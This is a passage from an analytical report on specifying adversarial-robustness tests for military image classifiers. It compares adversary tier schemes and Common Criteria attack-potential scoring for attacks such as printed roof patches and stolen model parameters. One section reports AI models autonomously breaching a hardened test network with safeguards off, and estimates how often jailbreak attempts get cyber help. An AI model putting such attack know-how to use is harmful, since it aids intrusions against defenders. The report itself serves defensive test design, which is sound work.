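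| II | As Tier I | As Tier I, with a wider choice of tools | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| III | Possibly parameters or training data stolen from a contractor | Online systems, through newly found flaws | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| IV | As Tier III, but from more targets | As Tier III, with a larger team | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| V | Probably the parameters, through tampered tools or hardware | Products before delivery | Not specified | Not specified | Years |
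| VI | Probably the parameters, through spies or physical theft | Almost any system, given enough time | Not specified | Not specified | Years |

The tiers give some guidance on knowledge and access, but none on queries or perturbation. "Years" describes how long a state can work on an operation, which might include preparing a camouflage pattern. A tester cannot use it to decide how many gradient steps to allow per picture, or how long to assume a crew has to fix a panel to a roof before a drone arrives. The tiers also omit the attacker's goal, so a tester would not know whether to try to hide a tank or make a bus look like one.

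### Predicting who can steal the model

The tiers are most useful for deciding whether the attacker in a test should have the model's parameters. The buyer also has to consider how well the developer protects those parameters, because a Tier II attacker can get a carelessly stored model and even a Tier IV attacker may fail to get a well-guarded one. The following table combines attacker tier with level of protection, using the Board's view of what each tier can do.

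| Protection of the parameters | Tiers I–II | Tiers III–IV | Tiers V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because anyone can download them | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Online server with known flaws | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Online server with every known flaw repaired | Black-box | White-box | White-box |
| Isolated network with ordinary commercial equipment | Black-box | Black-box | White-box |
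| Isolated network with checked suppliers and vetted staff | Black-box | Black-box | Depends on the target's value |

Where a developer keeps a classifier's parameters can determine whether it passes against a Tier II attacker. Three of the four defended models that Wang and colleagues tested would miss the 20 percent limit if the developer had published their parameters, but meet it if the parameters were on a well-maintained server. A contract that lists only "Tier II" does not specify which case applies.

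The table is too optimistic in places. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified Pentagon networks, and the Board rates the software behind that attack as Tier IV. Isolation therefore doesn't reliably keep out middle-tier attackers. A buyer should require the developer to demonstrate that the "black-box" label in the two isolated rows is accurate, for example by having a red team try to steal the parameters.

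A model on a captured drone also falls outside the table, because the enemy already has the hardware. The Board associates physical access with Tier VI, whose attackers can use spies and burglars to get it, but on a battlefield an ordinary infantry unit can pick up a crashed drone. Extracting the model's parameters may still require a laboratory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, describes research in which attackers with physical access to a graphics processor extracted an entire neural network from unencrypted data passing to and from it. The soldier who finds the drone and the engineer who reads its memory may belong to different tiers, and the buyer has to plan for them working together.

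Smith and Ingram also argue that someone who has already broken in will often find it more practical to attack the AI component directly than to compute an adversarial picture. They could alter the model's parameters, slow the system down or flood it with false alarms. This limits what a robustness test can establish about the higher tiers, because a classifier could withstand every altered picture and still fail if an intruder replaced it. If a contract names a tier, the contractor's computer security needs a separate test, because the attack success rate for altered pictures does not measure it.

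### Where the tiers mislead

Tier I attackers rely on other people's code. The Board recognised that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed. In network security, Tier I attackers are still usually weak, because defenders can repair the known flaws that the code exploits. With AI, the weakness comes from what the network has learned, so installing an update does not repair it. Some of the strongest code for attacking image classifiers is also public. Academic researchers developed AutoAttack and Square Attack, and anyone who can follow instructions can run them against a model whose parameters are available online.

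This affects military systems that started out as public models, because an attacker can download the original, which makes a good surrogate, without breaking into anything.

Physical attacks fit the tiers even less well. Painting a roof or opening a printed umbrella takes no hacking skill, so the person doing it may not qualify even for Tier I. A Tier VI intelligence service is still limited by the camera's resolution, however much it spends. But money can pay for a better pattern or a larger panel, so the system's buyer has to set limits on the panel itself in the requirement.

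The tiers also don't determine how many queries an attacker can make. Raising the cap from 100 queries per picture to 1,000 can turn a pass into a failure, yet either cap is compatible with a Tier II or a Tier IV attacker. A well-funded team could pay for more queries, but whether it can submit them depends on whether the model is on a public website, on a headquarters network or inside a drone that accepts input only from its operator.

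Tampering with the supply chain does not always require a Tier V state. In late 2022, according to Smith and Ingram, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public software index for the Python programming language. The package had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and some developers' computers installed it instead of the real one. Early in 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. These attacks reached developers through the supply chain, as a Tier V attack would, but anyone with an account could attempt something similar. If a buyer assumed that only states can tamper with components, a low-tier requirement would leave out checks that even the cheapest AI project needs.

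A single tier can therefore be too weak for one part of an attack and too strong for another. For example, a militia might download the public model behind a drone's classifier, run published code on a rented computer and paint the resulting pattern on a truck. Its knowledge is close to white-box, its skill is Tier I, and its perturbation budget is the area of a truck roof. If the buyer calls this "Tier I", a contractor may test with random noise. If the buyer calls it "Tier VI" because of the attacker's knowledge, the contractor may have to pay for defences against spies and altered chips, which are irrelevant to this attack. Assessing each resource separately, as the Common Criteria method for scoring attack effort does, avoids reducing them to one number.

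### How AI changes the price of a tier

The Board assumed in its prices that finding new flaws takes skilled people. Recent AI models can do some of this work. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

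For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of a run was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also reports. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent lower limit on its true success rate under those conditions is

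0.05^(1/12) = 78%

The Board assigns the discovery of new ways into a well-defended network to Tiers III and IV, and it defines Tier IV as well-funded professional teams. But one run costs $168, which is within the $40 to $4,000 that a toolkit for known flaws cost when the Board wrote. The price of the most expensive toolkit would pay for 23 runs. If a buyer in 2013 defined "Tier I" as an attacker with $4,000, that definition would now describe someone who could, in principle, pay for Tier IV work.

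The change was also fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test network that the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, OpenAI's models were reliably completing a much harder network.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 notes that the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender might have spotted the intrusion and cut it off. The $168 covers the run but not the cost of developing the model. In the Board's terms, anyone who uses such a model resembles a proxy, borrowing a capability they could not have built.

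*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, measured the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's own "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, which would cover much of what the Board expected of Tier IV.

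Low-tier attackers do not get the version that the institute tested. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help and Astra refused 91.5 percent. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent requests would get at least one answer about 59 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if some requests got past the safeguards much more easily than others. One answer is far from a completed attack, which takes many steps, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely.

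Attackers can avoid these safeguards by using other models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the agency found that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools did not give a typical attacker any new capability.

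By the Board's main criterion, those attackers are still in Tiers I and II. They have gained speed, scale and persistence, which are hard to account for in the Board's scheme. Scale is a major part of the difference between Tiers III and IV, and between Tiers V and VI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. One person with Tier II skills and many AI agents could then attack as many targets as a Tier IV team, and the Board's table has no row for such a person.

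The top tiers seem less affected by this change. The test on the simulated network did not cover bribing an engineer, altering a chip in a factory or hiding a device in an embassy typewriter. AI may make such operations easier to plan, but they still need people, premises and often years of patience.

For a military buyer, this mainly affects the table of protection and knowledge. The third row assumes that a Tier I or II attacker cannot get a model from an online server whose known flaws the developer has repaired. If such an attacker can rent the ability to find new flaws, the entry changes from black-box to white-box. The buyer should already assume white-box knowledge for a model on an ordinary company network without round-the-clock monitoring. The older assumption is easier to defend when there is an alert security team, though the institute's test provides no evidence either way.

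Contracts can last much longer than these assumptions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how the AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Over the two years that might separate a contract from its acceptance test, the two rates would multiply the length by

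2^(24/4.7) = 34 and 2^(24/8) = 8

Newer models have exceeded the earlier projections. Nobody knows whether the trend will last two more years, but even the slower rate would make a tier's price badly out of date by the time of the test.

A buyer who still wants to use a tier can describe it by what the attacker can do, not by cost, and state which AI models the attacker may use and as of what date. Shortly before the acceptance test, the buyer should review whether that attacker could have stolen the parameters by then. The roof panel's size and the drone's height will not need the same review, because cheaper hacking does not give the camera a clearer view of the pattern.

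## Adversary tiers in US weapon requirements

The Defense Science Board wrote its tiers for a strategy report, but the Pentagon also has a set made for weapon requirements. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviews whether a planned system could complete its mission under cyberattack. This review is called the Cyber Survivability Endorsement. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) explains how a sponsor, the office that writes a new system's requirements, turns an adversary tier into text that a contractor can build to.

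### Why the Joint Staff added the endorsement

In 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked for better cyber requirements because the Pentagon's operational testers kept finding the same serious flaws in almost every system. Programmes should have fixed these flaws before operational testing, when repairs were easier and cheaper. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement*, a Joint Staff briefing (Pitcher, 2023), calls the flaws the "dirty dozen".

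The contracts were partly to blame because their only cyber requirement was enough compliance with general security standards for an official to authorise the system's use. According to Pitcher, a system that meets 90 percent of those standards is not necessarily more survivable than one that meets 70 percent. It depends on which risks officials accepted in the functions the weapon needs to move, shoot and communicate. A 20 percent limit on attack success has much the same problem if the contract doesn't specify the attacks.

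In 2017 the Joint Staff added the endorsement to a mandatory survivability requirement in the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process that then governed joint weapon requirements. By July 2022 the Joint Staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents, covering over 200 systems.

### The five Adversary Threat Tiers

| Tier | What the adversary can do | Named example |
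|---|---|---|
| 1, nascent | Exploit known flaws, with little or no organisation and only public knowledge of the network | None |
| 2, limited | Use public and customised tools against known and unknown flaws, mainly on easily reached, unencrypted networks | None |
| 3, moderate | Write custom malware and reach some isolated networks, with a state's resources | None |
| 4, advanced | Run long, complex operations that combine several intelligence sources | The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and APT41, a Chinese hacking group |
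| 5, extreme | Move undetected through networks, and attack cloud services and supply chains | The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service |

Davidson, Pitcher and Correia's *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems* shows that the 2017 version had only four tiers, the highest being "advanced". The Joint Staff added a fifth, "extreme", in 2022, drawing on warnings about Russian and Chinese hackers that US agencies had published the year before. The description of Tier 4 stayed much the same, but a requirement to survive a Tier 4 adversary no longer covered the strongest one in the scheme. A contract that names a tier therefore has to name the edition as well.

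A requirement that cites a tier has to name the scheme it comes from. Only adversaries at Tier III and above can exploit unknown flaws in the Defense Science Board's scheme, whereas a Tier 2 adversary can do so in the Joint Staff's. Neither scheme includes a query budget, a perturbation budget or a number of hours.

### From a tier to a requirement

The tier is one of four scores that the sponsor combines:

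1. **Mission type (1 to 5).** Finance systems score 1 and nuclear weapon systems score 5. Weapons needed before or during the first 72 hours of a conflict score 3 or 4.
2. **Adversary threat tier (1 to 5).** The sponsor estimates the most likely and greatest threat where the system will operate.
3. **Cyber dependence (0 to 5).** This score reflects how far the system's critical functions rely on cyberspace, given its connections and what adversaries know about it.
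4. **Impact level (1 to 5).** The scale runs from negligible to catastrophic harm to the mission if someone compromises the system.

The result is a risk category from 0 to 5. The category determines which standard paragraph about the adversary and the necessary countermeasures goes into the requirements document. It also guides how many "cyber survivability attributes" the sponsor selects from a list of ten.

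| Risk category | Attributes to select |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 2–5 |
| 3 | 5–7 |
| 4 | 6–9 |
| 5 | 9–10 |

Six of the attributes help prevent an attack, for example by controlling who can access the system. Two limit the damage, one covers recovery and one covers adapting to new threats. The attributes are templates with blanks. The recovery attribute, for instance, requires the system to regain at least part of its capability between missions or within a number of hours that the sponsor fills in.

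Engineers then have to break each attribute down into testable specifications. Coen and Benn (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition*, report that Marine Corps programmes often listed the attributes without taking this step. Their team therefore wrote a guidebook of model specifications. One requires a system to be able to shut down non-critical functions. A programme might tailor it into a requirement that a tester can time, such as an automatic shutdown, in a stated order, within five seconds of detecting a critical overload or a verified cyberattack.

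A Marine Corps programme in risk category 3 tried a draft of the guidebook. It selected seven attributes, adapted 90 percent of its cyber specifications from the guidebook, and averaged eight verification methods per specification. This shows that the guidebook is usable, but the programme is still at too early a stage to show that the guidebook makes systems more survivable.

Coen and Benn's guidebook leaves the numerical thresholds to each programme manager because they depend on the system and its mission. The adversary's tier therefore does not determine the five seconds in the example. An AI buyer who started from a tier would likewise have to choose ε, the query budget and the maximum attack success rate.

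### How much latitude the scoring allows

The Joint Staff lets sponsors combine the four scores in several ways. The simplest is the high-water mark, which uses the highest score as the risk category. Sponsors can also analyse the risks function by function, collect expert opinions, or mix methods. The guide contains four worked examples.

| Example | Mission | Tier | Dependence | Impact | High-water mark | Category in the guide |
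|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic or national system | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Organisational support system | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sample requirements table | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Surveillance vehicle | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The support system departs from the high-water-mark rule, which would put it in category 4. The Joint Staff seems to have used judgement rather than averaging, since the support system's average is 1.75 and the strategic system's is only 4. The result is sensible, because an accounting system that depends heavily on networks, but faces only weak attackers and would do little harm if it failed, hardly needs the protection of a frontline weapon.

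The choice of method matters, though, because it can change the category, which affects how many attributes the support system needs. In category 1 it needs one to three, probably all for prevention. In category 4 it needs six to nine, including recovery and adaptation. The Joint Staff considers the process more important than exactness, and Pitcher advises sponsors to "scrutinize, but don't agonize". Pitcher's own example is category 4 by the high-water mark and category 3 or 4 by expert judgement.

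This latitude does little harm while a sponsor is still deciding what to buy. It becomes a problem if the contract only requires protection suited to a given tier, because the contractor can then pick the scoring method that gives the cheapest answer. The contract should state the category and the selected attributes, with every blank filled in. The category alone is too vague because the standard texts for categories 3 and 4 list the same countermeasures and differ mainly in that category 4 calls for the "best available" ones, which a tester can't measure.

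The guide's one safeguard against scores that are too low is that the sponsor must acknowledge and accept the risk in the requirements document if the risk category is below the adversary's tier. The support system doesn't trigger this rule because its tier and category are both 1, even though its cyber dependence is 4. This gap could affect AI systems in particular, because the Joint Staff expects that a requirement for AI alone may produce a high dependence score, which a sponsor could set aside without having to explain why.

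The high-water mark can cause the opposite problem. The surveillance vehicle in the guide's examples is an inconspicuous off-road car for gathering intelligence on Latin American drug cartels. The sponsor places the cartels in Tier 2, but the other three scores are 4, so the vehicle falls into category 4. The standard text for that category requires it to survive adversaries such as the GRU (Russian military intelligence) and APT41. The threat summary must still state the cartels' tier, so the requirements document describes two different adversaries. A tester could imitate a cartel or the GRU, depending on which part of the document they followed. A contractor who had priced the work to withstand a cartel would have good reason to object to a test that imitated the GRU.

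### How well the method fits AI

The surveillance vehicle would drive itself and recognise faces, so it would probably contain several AI models. The example applies all ten attributes to it, but none of them covers a person who holds a printed pattern in front of its cameras. The attributes protect the vehicle's computers, networks and data, which that person doesn't need to break into. The buyer would have to add a separate robustness requirement to cover this attack.

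The guide's questions about cyber dependence are more useful, and they translate easily to AI. Some concern "technical exposure", which is what an adversary knows about a system and can get hold of. Others concern the system's connections.

| Question in the guide | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| How much is known about the system? | Are the architecture, training data or parameters public, or those of the model it was built from? |
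| Has the technology been exported? | Could an enemy buy or capture a copy from another user? |
| Have manuals been released or compromised? | Does the enemy know which defences the system uses? |
| Have there been known thefts? | Has anyone stolen the parameters or training data? |
| What external connections does it have, and how often does it use them? | Who can submit queries, and how many? |

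A buyer could use the answers to decide whether the test should assume a white-box, gray-box or black-box attacker, and whether that attacker can make queries. But the Joint Staff's method combines the answers into a single dependence score and then into the risk category. A model with public parameters and no network connection might get the same score as a secret model on an internet server, even though the first needs a white-box test and the second needs a test with queries. The contract should therefore include the answers themselves.

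The Joint Staff also warns that one exploitable flaw could disable every system with the same configuration and connections, so buying more of them does not make a force safer. The same is true of drones with identical classifiers, even if they aren't connected.

The guide also tells sponsors to treat cyber as 0 or 1 when they work out which functions are critical, because it "does not degrade on a continuous analog scale". This premise, too, fits AI badly. It is a reasonable simplification for a break-in, since an intruder either controls the steering or doesn't. Although an attack on a single picture also either succeeds or fails, a classifier handles thousands of pictures, and the share it gets wrong rises gradually with the attacker's resources, as it did with the query cap in Liu and colleagues' tests. If a single success counted as a compromise, practically every classifier would fail,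 but if only total failure counted, a classifier that missed most of the enemy's tanks would pass.

The Joint Staff doesn't apply the premise consistently. Its recovery attribute allows partial capability, and the Joint Staff asks teams comparing possible systems to estimate how much each one's performance would degrade. One of the prevention attributes requires critical functions to stay above minimum performance thresholds. An AI buyer could use a robustness figure as one of these thresholds, such as 72 percent robust accuracy against a stated attacker for a vehicle detector.

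The tenth attribute, on adapting to new threats, can help limit the attacker's time. It requires a process for restoring a system's protection within a set number of hours after someone identifies a drop in that protection. A buyer could count the capture of a drone as such a drop and allow 72 hours to replace the model in the rest of the fleet. That limit gives the tester a definite number of queries to work with. At 864,000 a day, the enemy could still make about 2.6 million in that time, plus any made before anyone noticed the loss.

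### Whether the endorsement still applies

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the end of JCIDS, the process that had made the endorsement compulsory. Their memo, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, also told the joint council that approved requirements to stop validating the services' own documents as far as the law allowed. (The Department of War is the new name for the Department of Defense.) The deadline was 120 days, or mid-December 2025, and the change gave the job of setting requirements back to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

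Pitcher noted in 2023 that the endorsement was mandatory only for joint systems, although the Joint Staff encouraged other programmes to use it. With JCIDS gone, it no longer seems to be mandatory for joint systems either.

The method is still in use. In April 2026, Coen and Benn described the risk categories and attributes as current practice under the services' new requirements processes, and cited a 2025 edition of the Joint Staff's guide. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a web page from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, still offers programmes help with the endorsement. The Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR, updated its guidance two months after the order in its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025).

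No single scheme appears to have replaced the endorsement, but testing rules now serve part of its purpose. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February 25, applies to all of the department's systems, whatever their procurement route. Test teams must measure whether a system meets its specified cyber performance requirements while they attack it with methods representative of real threats. The manual also provides for "quantitative analysis of system performance degradations", which suits attack success rates much better than a score of either 0 or 1.

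These tests still depend on someone specifying the requirements first. Before 2025, the Joint Staff's reviewers would probably notice if a sponsor left the adversary tier out of a joint requirements document. In late 2026, a buyer has to check whether the service responsible for the system still asks for a tier and, if so, which edition of the guide it uses.

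## Scoring attack effort: the Common Criteria method

Threat tiers rank attackers. The main alternative is to rate each attack by the effort it takes, whoever carries it out. Evaluators do this under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing and certifying security products such as smartcards, and they call the effort "attack potential".

The points below come from the evaluators' manual, the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which the standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 18045. The fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 version in May 2026. The scoring annex, formerly guidance, is now a binding part of the standard. The new edition's list of main changes does not include the point values, but a buyer should check the 2022 points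 against the new edition before using them in a contract.

### Five factors, one total

An evaluator chooses a level for each factor and adds up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4. Each further month adds 3 until the fourth (13), then 2 until the sixth (17). Anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
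| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" if only particular teams at the developer have it, and "critical" if only a few individuals do. Access is "easy" if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. It is "difficult" if the attack takes at least a month of access or at least 100 copies. Evaluators can choose values in between. If a developer has altered a publicly available design, for example, knowledge can score between 0 and 3, which would suit a classifier built on a public model.

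The table has no row for motivation. The manual treats motivation as part of attack potential, but notes that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from it.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Strongest claim left if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Resists Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Resists Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Resists Moderate |
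| 25 or more | Beyond High | Resists High |

The laboratory lists possible attacks, scores each one, and tests those that analysis alone can't settle. Only successful attacks count against the product, so the lowest-scoring successful attack determines the result. In the manual's example, a product claimed to resist High attack potential fails because a 21-point attack breaks it.

### Two patches scored

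Suppose an enemy wants to use a printed roof panel to hide a truck from a drone's vehicle detector. The enemy could design the pattern on a surrogate model, without any inside knowledge, or with the detector's own stolen parameters. The scores below assume that both panels work, though outdoor trials cast doubt on this at greater heights.

| Factor | Surrogate model, no inside knowledge | Stolen parameters |
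|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | **4.** One month to collect pictures, train the surrogate, and print and try out the panel | **2.** Two weeks, because the enemy needs no surrogate |
| Expertise | **3.** Proficient: can train a model and adapt published attack code | **3.** The same |
| Knowledge | **0.** Public information only | **7.** Sensitive, if only the developer's model team has the parameters |
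| Window of opportunity | **1.** Easy: one pass by one drone | **1.** The same |
| Equipment | **0.** Standard: a rented graphics processor, a small drone and a print shop | **0.** The same |
| Total | **8, Basic** | **13, Enhanced-Basic** |

Here the theft adds points only under knowledge. The manual defines elapsed time as the time taken to find the weakness, develop the attack and mount it. It does not mention time spent stealing information, so another evaluator could reasonably count that time too. The next table changes one judgement at a time.

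| Change | New total | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: the work takes two months | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Surrogate: the enemy needs hundreds of linked computers | 12 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Surrogate: ready-made software lets a layman do it | 5 | Basic |
| Stolen parameters: only a few individuals had access to them | 17 | Moderate |
| Stolen parameters: two months spent on the theft count | 21 | High |
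| Stolen parameters: the developer had already published them | 6 | Basic |

Under the original scores, the attack with less information takes less effort. If the surrogate patch works, the detector fails at every level. If only the patch made with stolen parameters works, the detector can still be rated as resistant to Basic attack potential. A contract that requires resistance to "Basic" would therefore not cover stolen parameters, while "Enhanced-Basic" would cover them only if the evaluator scored that attack at 13 or below. The buyer would be letting the evaluator choose between a black-box and a white-box test.

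An attack gets no score if the window of opportunity is too short to carry it out. The manual gives the example of a key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks. The stolen-parameter patch should still get a score, even if the buyer can replace the model in every drone within 72 hours of a theft, because the buyer may not notice the theft and a pattern prepared on the old model may transfer to its replacement.

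Evaluators of some products already use adapted versions of the method. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), European guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library, scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then adds the two scores. The two scores differ greatly for a printed pattern, which may take a month to design but only an afternoon to print and fix in place. A buyer who expects a state to share its patterns should consider the score for carrying out the attack on its own.

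The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) forbids evaluators from scoring each step of an attack separately and adding up the results. A theft followed by a patch therefore gets one value per factor for the whole sequence. For expertise, under the general manual, this is normally the highest level any step requires. If the theft required an expert, the stolen-parameter patch would score 16, which is Moderate, instead of 13.

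### Fake faces and fingerprints

Biometric testing combines levels of attack effort with a maximum attack success rate, which the Common Criteria total does not include. As with a roof patch, the attacker presents a physical object to a sensor, such as a mask or a rubber fingerprint. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and sorts these fakes into three levels of attack effort.

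| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Fake face | Fake fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Photo on paper or a phone | Paper printout |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, or video of the person | Gelatine or silicone cast |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask | 3D-printed finger |

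The levels also depend on how hard it is to get the victim's photograph, fingerprint or voice recording. FIDO puts an attack in Level B if any one of its factors reaches that level, rather than adding up points. A fake that a layman can make in an hour is therefore still Level B if it needs a hard-to-get video of the victim.

For each product, a laboratory chooses six types of Level A fake and eight of Level B. It makes one fake of each type for each of 15 people and presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries per type and 2,100 in all. None of the certifications requires a Level C test.

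| Certification | Maximum success rate for each type | Maximum across all types |
|---|---|---|
| BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
| BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
| Face checks against identity documents | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

BioLevel 2 sets a stricter limit than BioLevel 1, but both use attacks from the same two levels. The higher number therefore does not mean resistance to a more capable attacker.

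A limit on each type of attack is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a face checker stops every attempt with 13 types of fake but accepts a paper mask half the time. It accepts 75 of 2,100 attempts overall, or 3.6 percent, which is within the 4 percent limit, but its 50 percent rate for the paper mask is far above the 7 percent limit for a single type. A military buyer could likewise set a limit for each kind of patch, so that good results against easy patches can't offset a failure against a hard one.

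FIDO measures the success rate per transaction, which ends when the system accepts or rejects the person. A phone may allow five transactions before it asks for a PIN. With a 7 percent success rate and independent tries, an attacker would get in

1 − 0.93⁵ = 30%

of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a fake that fails once is likely to fail again. The laboratory normally turns off any limit on tries during the test, so the certified percentage is not the risk that a thief with five tries gets into the phone.

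Two of FIDO's simplifications would not suit a military system. FIDO assumes that the attacker has only public knowledge of the product and can easily get a copy, since anyone can buy one. An enemy may have stolen parameters, or may never have had a copy of the drone. FIDO also excludes attacks that bypass the camera and inject a digital image.

FIDO expects an attack's level to change as more people learn how to carry it out. It added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in 2023, and an animation made from a single photograph with cheap, readily available software now counts as Level A. A buyer who writes levels of effort into a long contract needs a similar way to revise them.

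The laboratory gives the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test. Half of the Level B types must suit the tested product's technology. A buyer of a vehicle detector could likewise have testers design some of the patches against the delivered detector.

### A table for image recognition

ISO/IEC 25959, a proposed standard, would adapt the Common Criteria table to deep-learning image recognition, including face recognition, video surveillance and self-driving vehicles. It is partly meant to save evaluators work. They have to search public sources for attacks, and the proposal reports about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common software flaw. With a suitable table, a laboratory could discard any attack that takes more effort than the product has to resist.

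According to the proposal, the general table can't be used for deep learning without changes or extra guidance, because it contains nothing specific to attacks on deep learning. The proposal would keep the five factors but describe them in researchers' terms: black-box or white-box knowledge, hours of graphics-processor time, the minimum number of queries, and how noticeable the alteration is. It would also explain how to match the Common Criteria's four ratings to the three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It includes three examples.

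| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal use that isn't critical to security | Black-box attacks by people who know little about deep learning |
| Significant | An automated checkout that recognises goods | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world |
| High | Object detection in a self-driving vehicle | White-box attacks, including on the defences, and digital attacks adapted to real viewing conditions |

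At the low level, the laboratory would ignore attacks in which someone trains a model to produce patches. Yet the surrogate patch above involves training a model and scored only 8 under the general table, well within Basic. The proposal seems to treat training a model as a rare skill, but free software and rented computers have made it common. According to the general manual, freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack.

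According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), the standard was still a working draft in March 2026, and the group had begun a wider project on evaluating AI under the Common Criteria. The 25959 proposal assigns no points to queries or processor time, so a buyer cannot yet use it to score an attack.

### What the total hides

Adding the points treats the factors as interchangeable. The manual justifies this on the grounds that expertise or equipment can often replace time. But a layman who works for seven months with public information and a laptop scores 19, and so does a team of experts in several fields who need one day and the developer's most closely guarded secrets (8 for expertise plus 11 for knowledge). Both attacks are rated Moderate, but they call for different defences. Replacing the model every three months might stop the layman, while better protection of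 the secrets would stop the team.

The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators can also disagree about the levels, even for the same panel on the same truck. For the surrogate patch, one evaluator might assume two weeks' work by a layman with ready-made software and no need for access, for a total of 2 (Basic). Another might assume two months' work by an expert with specialised equipment and easy access, for a total of 18 (Moderate).

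Even the manual's worked example is inconsistent. An attacker guesses a user's pass number, which must have at least four digits, all different, and cannot be a run such as 7654. There are 5,026 possible four-digit numbers, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so this takes about 42 hours, which scores 1 point for time. The manual gives a total of 1, but it also calls the attacker's access "easy", which scores another point in its table. It then rates the attack as below Basic, although Basic starts at 0.

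The example also shows that the number of attempts affects the score only through the time they take. At one query a second, 100 queries take less than two minutes and 15,000 take just over four hours, so both score 0. In Liu and colleagues' test, going from 100 to 15,000 queries took the RayS attack from within a 20 percent limit to far above it.

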